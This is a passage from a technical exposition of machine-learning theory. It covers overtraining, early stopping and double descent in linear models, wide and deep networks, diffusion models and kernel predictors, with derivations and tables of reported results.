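The advantage of large students depended on stopping early. After very long training, the best student had only about 60 hidden units. Overtraining also grew with the noise, roughly in proportion to 1/SNR. At an SNR of 0.01, every student with more than 300 units could memorise the labels, and none predicted well even at its best stopping time. At an SNR of 10, the largest student had the lowest test error even without early stopping, and that error was close to the lowest possible.

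### Very wide networks

To see when a network that trains every layer is nearly linear, write θ for all its weights and biases, θ₀ for their starting values and f₀(x) for the starting prediction. For small changes in θ, the prediction is approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f₀(x) lists the derivatives of the starting prediction with respect to every parameter. This is linear regression with ∇f₀(x) as the input, θ − θ₀ as the weights and y − f₀(x) as the label. Now p is the total number of parameters, and the covariance of the gradients replaces the input covariance. The prediction can still be a very nonlinear function of x.

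The neural tangent kernel, Θ, is the matrix of inner products between the gradients on the n training examples. Θ/n plays the same role as XXᵀ/n in the linear model, so the training error along an eigenvector of Θ/n with eigenvalue s decays as exp(−ts).

The linear approximation is accurate for wide networks because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, dividing the output by √m makes it of order 1 at the start of training and makes its derivative with respect to a single weight of order 1/√m. If about m weights each move by order 1/√m, the output can change by order 1, which is enough to fit the labels. The second-order terms that the linear formula omits are only of order m × (1/√m) × (1/m) = 1/√m.

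Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) prove in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, for networks with any fixed number of layers, gradient descent stays within a distance of order 1/√m of the path of the linearised network, where m is the width of the hidden layers. This holds if the hidden layers are wide enough and the learning rate is below a threshold. The linearisation works for other losses too, but the exponential solution requires squared loss.

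Lee and colleagues tested how weight changes scale with the hidden-layer width m by training networks with three hidden ReLU layers on 128 MNIST digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell as 1/√m. Between hidden layers, where the change is spread over about m² weights, it fell as 1/m. The kernel's relative change also fell at close to 1/m, faster than the 1/√m that the theory guarantees. They also found excellent agreement with the linearised predictions for practical architectures, including a wide residual network.

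A fully trained linearised network generally keeps part of its random starting function on new inputs, because the training data do not determine its predictions everywhere. Random starting weights have the same effect in the linear model's frozen directions, which training does not change.

This theory does not cover the peak at γ = 1. It keeps the training set fixed while the width grows, so the approximation is good only when p is far larger than n.

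### The linear model inside a linearised network

When the number of inputs d is large and similar to n, a linearised fully connected network behaves on new examples like ridge regression on the raw inputs. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this result before extending it to generative models.

For such networks, the kernel between two inputs x and x′ is approximately a function h of x·x′/d. Assume isotropic inputs, and suppose that h has slope 1 and no constant or quadratic term at zero. Two different examples are almost perpendicular, so x·x′/d is close to zero and h is almost linear there. An example's inner product with itself, divided by d, is close to 1. The whole kernel matrix is therefore approximately

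XXᵀ/d + cI, where c = h(1) − 1

The kernel between a new input and each training example is also linear, so the fully trained network predicts like ridge regression with penalty λ = cd/n, even though it fits every training label exactly. The constant c lets the network correct its predictions at the training examples with almost no effect elsewhere.

The best ridge penalty for d inputs is (d/n)/SNR, so this built-in penalty is ideal when c = 1/SNR. For example, h(x) = x + 0.2x³ gives c = 0.2. With n = d, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the network's excess error is then 1.79, the lowest that any ridge penalty can achieve. The minimum-norm linear model also fits the labels exactly, but its error is infinite here. With a weaker nonlinearity, where c = 0.01, the network's excess error would rise to 4.8.

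The drawback is that the network learns only the linear part of the rule. More generally, with about d^k samples, such a network can learn at most a polynomial of degree k, so even quadratic rules require on the order of d² samples.

### Training both layers

Advani and Saxe repeated the experiment with the 30-unit teacher, but trained both layers of the student. Each hidden unit then adds 15 input weights and one output weight, so the number of parameters matches the number of samples, 300, at about 19 hidden units. Overtraining peaked close to this width, which was also roughly where the students could first reach zero training error.

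With early stopping and small starting weights, very large students again did best. A student with 34,430 hidden units, or 115 per training example, predicted well. Without early stopping, the best student had only about five hidden units.

Advani and Saxe caution that the linear analysis can hold only approximately here. With a fixed first layer, the test error at the critical point keeps growing as training continues, as in the linear model. When both layers train, the error appears to level off, but at a much higher value than for other widths. The linear model predicts where the worst overtraining occurs, but not how large the error eventually becomes. A student with 19 hidden units is also far too narrow for the infinite-width argument to explain why the peak is there.

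They also trained students to separate 1,024 images of handwritten 7s and 9s from MNIST, using targets of ±1 and squared loss. They report the same pattern whether the first layer was fixed or both layers were trained. Overtraining was greatest when the number of parameters was close to the number of samples, and the largest students performed best. The evidence is weaker than for the artificial teacher because these runs lasted only 5,000 passes through the data, instead of 75,000 or more, and the peaks were less distinct.

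The range of student sizes was also a problem. With a fixed first layer, the critical point is at 1,024 hidden units, and the largest student had only 1,740. With both layers trained, each hidden unit has 785 weights, so the number of parameters matches the number of samples between one and two hidden units. The experiment gives stronger evidence for the advantage of large students than for the exact location of the peak.

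### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network still computes a linear function of its input, so comparing it with ordinary linear regression isolates the effect of depth on training.

Let the network have D weight matrices, small random starting weights and one output. Advani and Saxe show that its training then approximately reduces to one shared number u and one number zⱼ for each input direction. The network's overall weight along direction j is uzⱼ. In the notation used here,

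dzⱼ/dt = u gⱼ and du/dt = (D − 1) u^((2D−4)/(D−1)) Σ zⱼgⱼ

where gⱼ = sⱼ(b₀ⱼ − uzⱼ) + eⱼ is exactly the rate of change in the single-layer equation, with uzⱼ as the current weight. Depth adds only the factor u, which all directions share. Directions with small eigenvalues still learn last, and those with an eigenvalue of zero remain frozen.

Because u starts small, a deep network begins with a plateau. In a single direction with s = 1, a true weight of 1 and no noise, one layer recovers half the true weight at t = 0.7. Two layers with equal starting values and an overall starting weight of 0.0001 take until t = 4.6, and three layers with the same start take until about t = 21. Larger starting weights would shorten the plateau but reduce accuracy, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

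The reduced equations closely matched full simulations at several depths. Early stopping should therefore help deep linear networks for the same reason that it helps shallow ones. The result covers only networks with a single output. Advani and Saxe note that, unlike shallow networks, deep networks with several outputs can learn in distinct stages.

### Two training times in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, researchers add known noise to real images and fit a network to predict that noise, usually with squared loss. This makes each noise level a regression problem. A network that solved these problems perfectly for a finite training set would reproduce the training images.

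In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long it takes to reach that point. They trained U-Nets, a standard type of convolutional network for images, on 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 × 32 pixels from the CelebA data set. The networks had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters. A generated face counted as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

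For networks with 4 million parameters, image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images, n. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image, so the period between peak quality and memorisation, when training could usefully stop, grew with n. With 1,024 training images, the network had memorised nothing after 190,000 steps, but after 1.62 million steps 47% of its outputs reproduced training images. With 32,768 images, test and training losses were still close after 11 million steps.

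Both times were inversely proportional to the network's width, so the smallest training set with a useful stopping window was about the same for all three network sizes, a little over 300 images by these figures.

The time to memorise grew in proportion to n even when Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the full data set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. The result therefore can't be explained by small data sets repeating each image more often. On artificial data, the Adam optimiser, which most diffusion models use, gave the same two phases in far fewer steps.

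The linear model may explain this. All the images contribute to the gradient in the directions they share, so the speed of learning there hardly depends on n. Each image also has a component almost perpendicular to the other images. Only that image moves the weights along this component, and it contributes 1/n of the average gradient, so fitting the component takes time proportional to n.

Bonnaire and colleagues make this precise for random features and Gaussian data, with far more features than examples. The covariance of the features then has two separate groups of eigenvalues that affect the error. The large ones do not depend on n and set the time needed to generalise. The smaller ones lie between

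a + b(1 − √(p/n))² and a + b(1 + √(p/n))²

where p is the number of features, and a and b depend on the noise level and the activation function. Apart from the constants, these are the Marchenko–Pastur edges with γ = p/n. For large p/n, they are proportional to 1/n, which gives the linear growth in memorisation time. In simulations with 6,400 features and 400 to 3,200 examples, the training and test losses separated at times that followed this scaling. For the U-Nets, the theory predicts how the times grow with n but not their actual values.

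Nicoletti and colleagues extend the calculation to data with unequal classes. The class with the higher variance is usually learned and memorised first, although a strong imbalance in the number of examples can reverse this order. As a result, no single stopping time is best for every class, just as none is best for every direction in linear regression. Their predicted losses closely matched those of gradient descent with 6,000 features and 3,000 examples, and agreed qualitatively with U-Nets trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images.

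### Exact curves for linearised diffusion models

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues calculate the training and test errors of diffusion models in the linearised regime, with the number of training examples proportional to the number of inputs d. Their model can represent the memorising solution, but gradient flow takes a very long time to reach it.

The model learns the covariance of the data on timescales of order d, starting with the directions of largest variance, and the test error reaches its minimum. Training then takes a time of order n to fit a localised correction around each example. Because this correction accounts for the training image, the linear part of the model starts to treat the whole input as noise. The training error tends to zero while the test error rises to a plateau. The model memorises its examples only after a time that grows faster than any power of d, and this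 doubles the test error.

One of their examples uses isotropic Gaussian data of variance 1 at a noise level where noise makes up 33% of the input variance. Their formulas give these errors per dimension for predicting the added noise:

| Prediction | Test error |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 |
| Always zero | 1.00 |
| Plateau after overfitting | 2.03 |
| Full memorisation | 4.07 |

Label noise does not cause this overtraining. In high dimensions, a noisy image can almost always be matched to the training image it came from, so the regression problem on the training set is effectively noiseless. In ordinary linear regression with isotropic inputs, test error can rise only if there is label noise, so that part of the linear explanation does not apply here.

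At training times of order d, the proven bound on the gap between the formulas and the kernel model's actual errors shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues illustrate the curves with 240 examples, using a linearised estimator rather than a trained network.

The theory also implies that a model can overfit without memorising. It can fit its training objective almost perfectly and still produce new samples, because each image stays almost perpendicular to every training example while it is being generated and so misses the localised corrections. This is hard to reconcile with the U-Nets, which began to copy training images after a training time proportional to n. But those experiments kept the image size fixed, so they did not test how the memorisation time grows with d.

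The linearised model differs more from U-Nets in the samples it generates. It uses only the covariance of its training data, and its samples are Gaussian whatever the data look like. Images of faces are not Gaussian, so U-Nets that generate convincing faces must use something the linearised model lacks, such as convolutional structure or features learned during training.

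## Where do deep networks depart from the linear model?

With isotropic inputs and noisy labels, the linear model always has a finite best stopping time, and training for much longer raises the test error. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that small and shallow image classifiers behaved the same way, but large, deep ones did not.

### Networks that memorise without overtraining

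The networks learned to tell cats from dogs on a fixed set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs labelled correctly and 1,400 automobiles each randomly labelled cat or dog. Nothing in a picture of an automobile predicts its label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising them. During training, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tracked the share of 2,000 new cats and dogs that the network misclassified and the share of training automobiles whose random labels it had not yet fitted.

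They compared six architectures. The simplest was a convolutional network with fixed random features, which trains only its output weights. The others were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image, up to a total of roughly 700,000. The trainable networks were trained with squared loss for 1,500 passes through the data, without weight decay or data augmentation. Each curve is an average over about 30 random starts.

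As the linear model predicts, test error in the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower trainable networks fell at first, then rose as they fitted the random labels. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and their error barely rose afterwards.

Fitting a label here means getting its sign right, whereas zero squared loss requires an output of exactly 1 or −1. The training loss was still positive and slowly falling when the runs ended, so they don't show what happens at an exact fit. Still, the result held up when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová changed the training procedure:

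| What changed | Range tested | Result for large, deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and training recipe | Cross-entropy with random crops, flips and a varying learning rate, in five architectures | Test error levelled off near its minimum |
| Optimiser | Adam, no momentum, half the learning rate, larger batches | The late rise stayed smaller than in the other networks |
| Training images | 1,536 to 9,216, in a 16-layer residual network | No substantial late rise |
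| Share of random labels | Up to 80%, in the same network | Test error levelled off at different heights, with no substantial late rise |

### A kernel that makes early stopping unnecessary

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a model in which training to an exact fit can be the best choice. The inputs are random points on a high-dimensional sphere. A fraction u of the labels is random, and the others are the sign, 1 or −1, of a linear rule. The predictor is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. The similarity between two inputs x and x′, called the kernel, depends only on x·x′/d, where d is the dimension of the inputs.

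As in the linearised networks of the previous section, the kernel matrix of the training examples is approximately proportional to

XXᵀ/d + cI

The linear part, XXᵀ/d, can learn the rule. The higher-order part, cI, fits individual labels but has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. The constant c is the strength of the higher-order part relative to the linear part.

Let a be the vector of coefficients in the weighted sum. Gradient flow on the kernel predictor changes a at the rate y − (XXᵀ/d + cI)a. The linear part of the predictor has weights w = Xᵀa/d, and multiplying the equation for a by Xᵀ/d gives

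dw/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xw)/d − cw

This is gradient flow for linear regression with a ridge penalty, so the built-in penalty of linearised networks acts throughout training, not only at the end. The higher-order part fits what the penalised linear part does not, so the training error still goes to zero.

As before, this penalty is ideal when c equals the ratio of noise to signal. A linear function can explain at most a fraction 2(1 − u)²/π of the label variance. The rest acts as noise, partly because some labels are random and partly because a sign is not a linear function. The ideal value is therefore

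c* = π/(2(1 − u)²) − 1

If c is below c*, the penalty is too weak to prevent overtraining, so the best stopping time is finite. If c is above c*, test error falls throughout training but ends higher than necessary because the penalty is too strong. If c = c*, training to an exact fit gives the lowest test error that any kernel of this type reaches at any time.

With 20% random labels, c* is 1.45. For as many examples as inputs, the formulas give these shares of misclassified new inputs:

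| c | Best stopping time | Error at that time | Error after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Finite | 30.9% | 39.2% |
| 0.1 | Finite | 30.9% | 33.9% |
| 1.45 | Unlimited | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 10 | Unlimited | 31.5% | 31.5% |

The critical kernel beats every stopping time because no single stopping time suits every direction. The best ridge penalty does so in linear regression for the same reason. The kernel's advantage over a well-chosen stopping time is less than 0.02 percentage points in this example, though it is larger when training starts from random coefficients. Its main benefit is that it removes the need to choose when to stop.

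The critical value c* does not depend on the number of examples, and it stays the same for anisotropic inputs as long as the input variances are bounded and the rule does not weight high-variance directions more heavily. On CIFAR-10, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that test error clearly rose late in training for some Gaussian kernels and rose little or not at all for others. A kernel without a late rise was not necessarily the most accurate, which matches the last row of the table.

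They leave open how a deep network could come to behave like the critical kernel. In their model someone chooses c before training, whereas a network would have to build a suitable representation from the data. This is harder to explain because c* depends on the noise level, rising from 0.94 with 10% random labels to 38 with 80%. A fixed kernel that avoided overtraining at both levels would have far too strong a penalty at the lower one. The residual network avoided a substantial late rise in test error at both levels, so if the analogy with kernels is right, it probably adapted its representation to the data.

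### When the features change

The linear model and the kernel model use fixed features, but a network that trains its hidden layers changes its features during training, which is called feature learning. Suppose the inputs are isotropic, a hidden unit outputs w·x, where w has length 1, and the rule depends linearly on a single direction. If the cosine of the angle between w and that direction is 0.1, the unit's output can explain only 1% of the signal. If training rotates w until the cosine is 0.9, the output can explain 81%, which makes the regression problem for the output weight much easier.

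For squared loss, the training errors still follow the linear model's equation, with the neural tangent kernel in place of XXᵀ. But the kernel's eigenvalues now change during training and its eigenvectors rotate, which mixes errors from different directions. The starting eigenvalues therefore no longer determine the whole training curve. The proof that fitted noise can only add to the test error over time also fails, because it relies on fixed eigenvectors.

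### Learning first, overfitting much later

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) calculates how feature learning affects overtraining in a network with one hidden layer of m units. The network multiplies each unit's output by an output weight and averages the results. The labels are noisy and depend on only one linear combination of the d Gaussian inputs. As the network grows, the number of samples n grows in proportion to md, so the ratio of parameters to samples stays fixed.

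If the output weights start at a size that does not depend on m, the hidden units first turn towards the direction that determines the labels. Training and test error fall together, in a time that does not depend on m. The gap between them stays small until a time of order m, when the network begins to fit the noise. Training error then goes to zero, test error rises, and the hidden units lose most of their alignment with that direction. Montanari and Urbani call this loss of alignment "feature unlearning".

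The delay occurs because the network needs large output weights to fit noise. By a theorem Peter Bartlett published in 1996, the network's capacity to fit noise is at most proportional to the average size of its output weights times √(d/n). Since n is proportional to md, the output weights must grow to order √m before the network can fit all the noise, which takes time of order m.

In the linear model, training recovers signal and fits noise at the same rate along each direction. In the deep networks considered here, the two happen at different times, and the gap between them widens as the network gets larger. Larger networks therefore overfit later, assuming the amount of data grows with the size of the network.

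The size of the starting weights also matters. If the output weights start at order √m, the network quickly learns the best linear approximation to the rule. Its hidden weights then move a long way without aligning with the relevant direction, and the test error never gets as low as it does when the weights start small.

The calculation uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, and it replaces the network's errors with Gaussian variables of the same mean and covariance. Its predictions agreed well with simulations of real two-layer networks. Montanari and Urbani also prove that the gap between test and training error stays small for times much shorter than m^(1/4), a weaker guarantee than the predicted delay of order m.

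This theory agrees with the late rise in test error in the two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, but the delay alone does not explain the results for the deeper networks. In the theory, test error rises while the network fits the noise, but the deeper networks had already fitted the sign of every random label without a substantial rise in test error.

### Double descent with feature learning

Double descent can also occur when the features change. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies networks whose hidden units square their inputs. The prediction depends on the d × m matrix of hidden weights, W, only through Z = WWᵀ. The teacher has the same form, with a matrix Z*. The widths of both networks grow in proportion to d, and the number of samples in proportion to d².

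The prediction is linear in Z, so fitting Z directly would be linear regression on products of pairs of inputs. Gradient flow changes W instead, which makes the training dynamics nonlinear. With unlimited data and no penalty, the equation is

dW/dt = 2(Z* − Z)W

In one dimension this becomes dz/dt = 4(z* − z)z. Starting from a small value, z grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at z*. In the linear model, z would instead approach z* exponentially from the start.

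With limited data and a small ridge penalty, the student converges to a noisy version of the teacher's matrix, with its eigenvalues shifted down by a constant and only the m largest positive ones kept. The variance of the added noise is proportional to the student's squared error plus half the label noise variance, all divided by n/d², so errors caused by limited data act like extra label noise.

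In simulations with 100 inputs, 40 student units and 30 teacher units, the test error fell and then rose during training. With enough label noise, the final error also showed double descent as the number of samples grew, peaking near the point where the student could just fit the training data. A stronger ridge penalty lowered the peak, as in the linear model. However, some overtraining occurred even without label noise, which is impossible in isotropic linear regression.

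The peak's location also differs. It depends on both widths and the noise level, and cannot be found by counting weights. When the labels are mostly noise and the student has at least d hidden units, the equations give a peak at n = d²/4. The symmetric matrix Z has about d²/2 free entries, and requiring it to have no negative eigenvalues halves the number of labels it can fit. A student with d hidden units has d² weights, four times the number of samples at the peak, and adding hidden units does not move the peak.

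Martin and colleagues, unlike Montanari and Urbani, find that learning and overfitting happen on the same timescale. They mention several possible reasons for the difference, including the quadratic hidden units and a teacher that depends on many directions instead of one. Their derivation is not fully rigorous either, but its predictions for the final error match simulations closely.

### Is the number of parameters the right measure of size?

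Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that double descent outside deep learning comes from plotting error against the raw number of parameters. They reanalysed the experiments of Belkin and colleagues. In the decision-tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree and then averaged more and more trees. Test error peaked at the switch between the two methods, and switching earlier moved or removed the peak.

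Linear regression has a similar switch at p = n. Beyond it, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to combining the p features into n principal components, which are the directions in which the training features vary, and fitting one weight to each. Extra features improve the components, but the number of fitted weights stays at n. Curth and colleagues varied the number of components and the number of extra features separately, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error fell and then rose as they added components, but fell steadily as they added extra features.

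They also propose a different measure of size. Every prediction of a linear student is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number of parameters is n times the average squared length of these weights on test inputs. Label noise reaches the predictions through the same weights, so in the notation used here this number is n times the variance divided by σ². In the isotropic model it equals

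p/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and n/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

With 100 samples, a student with 50 weights has 100 effective parameters, one with 90 has 900, and one with 1,000 has only 11. Let P be the effective number divided by n. The excess error above the critical point is then

r²/(1 + P) + σ²P

For an SNR above 1, this is an ordinary U-shaped curve in P. The second descent is the part of the U where the error falls as the effective size shrinks.

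Allerbo and Schön (2026) object in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that the effective number of parameters implicitly uses the test error to define complexity, which rules out double descent by construction. The isotropic formula supports them, because the effective number of parameters is the variance in different units. It describes how sensitive the predictions are to noise but does not independently explain why that sensitivity peaks.

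Their own measure is 1 minus the average squared cosine between the feature vectors of two different inputs. It equals 1 − 1/p for isotropic Gaussian inputs, so it rises with p and double descent remains. But this formula does not contain n, so the measure alone cannot predict where the peak is.

For neural networks, Allerbo and Schön average the measure over training, giving more weight to steps that reduce the loss more. On CIFAR-10, test error showed double descent when plotted against the number of hidden units, but not when plotted against this average, because the largest networks had lower complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports a similar pattern using Curth and colleagues' measure. As networks with one hidden layer grew beyond the size needed to fit their training data, their effective number of parameters on test images fell.

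*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) instead attributes the second descent to a fall in effective dimensionality, which counts the parameters that the data determine well. Curth and colleagues object to a related measure, based on the curvature of the training loss, because it does not fall in linear regression once p exceeds n. In the isotropic model with p > n, the curvature has n positive eigenvalues and none shrinks as p grows, so a count based on them cannot fall either.

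Another option is to measure effective model complexity, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes as the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error on average. This definition can account for the peak at d²/4 in quadratic networks, which the raw count of weights cannot. However, measuring it usually takes many training runs.

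These measures change only the horizontal axis of the plot, not the linear model's error for a given n and p. The choice of measure matters more for networks that learn features, because using the number of parameters can put the peak in the wrong place. There may also be no peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that scaling studies of language models generally do not show double descent, and suggests that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent may be the reason. Many language models are also trained on most of their data only once, which prevents overtraining.

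### Classification error

Image classifiers predict a category, so their test error is usually the share of wrong answers. If a linear student predicts only the sign of xᵀβ₀, the length of its weight vector doesn't matter. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, its error rate is the angle between β and β₀ divided by 180 degrees. For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the converged students from earlier sections have these errors:

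| γ | Excess squared error | Share of wrong signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 30% |
| 1 | Infinite | 50% |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 41% |

The peak stays at γ = 1, but it is now finite, because fitted noise can at worst make the student guess at random. Close to the peak, the students at γ = 0.9 and 1.1 have a larger squared error than an untrained student, but still get about 70% of the signs right. The second minimum moves from γ = 1.81 to

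γ = 1 + 1/√(1 + SNR)

which is 1.41 here. It now exists at every SNR, whereas for squared error it requires an SNR above 1. Measuring classification error therefore changes the numbers a great deal, but the double descent remains.

Training with cross-entropy is a larger change, because the errors no longer obey a linear equation, so the exponential formulas do not apply. In the cross-entropy runs of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, the training loss kept falling long after the networks had fitted every label, while the test error stayed almost constant. The large networks trained with squared loss behaved similarly, so the choice of loss does not explain why the networks avoided overtraining.

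### Label noise that depends on the input

In the linear model, every label has the same noise variance. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the random labels were all on automobiles, which a network might learn to treat separately from cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with the random labels on cats and dogs. With squared loss, the larger deep networks still reached their lowest test error after memorising the random labels. Their test error later rose less than that of the fixed-feature and two-layer networks, although the rise was now visible in some of the deeper architectures. With cross-entropy, test error again stayed close to its minimum.

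The linear model can easily include noise whose variance depends on the input, as long as the noise averages to zero for every input. Suppose the variance is σ²x₁², where x₁ is the first input coordinate. Its average is still σ², but with many Gaussian examples the noise acting on the first weight has three times the usual variance, because x₁⁴ averages 3. The noise acting on the other weights has the usual variance. Such noise changes the best stopping time for individual directions, but training still fits signal and noise in the same way.

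One-sided errors do not average to zero for a given image, so no value of σ² can represent them. If people often label cats as dogs but never dogs as cats, the errors change the rule that the labels follow, and more data only makes the student learn the wrong rule more accurately.

### Large learning rates

In linear regression, gradient descent converges only if the step size is below 2/s_max, where s_max is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance. All exact fits have the same curvature, so a given step size is stable for all of them or for none and cannot favour one over another.

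In a network with more than one layer, a large step size can change which solution training finds as well as how fast it gets there. Suppose a model predicts the product of its two weights, uv, and the target is 1. Its loss is (uv − 1)²/2, and every pair with uv = 1 is an exact fit. The largest curvature at such a point is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 4. It can stay near (1, 1), but a small disturbance near (4, 0.25) grows until the weights move away.

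This is a qualitative difference from the linear model, but the CIFAR-10 experiments do not show how much it affects overtraining. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová halved the learning rate in some runs and raised it up to eightfold in others, together with the batch size. The late rise in test error varied but stayed small in the large, deep networks. Much larger steps, or large steps without larger batches, could have a stronger effect.
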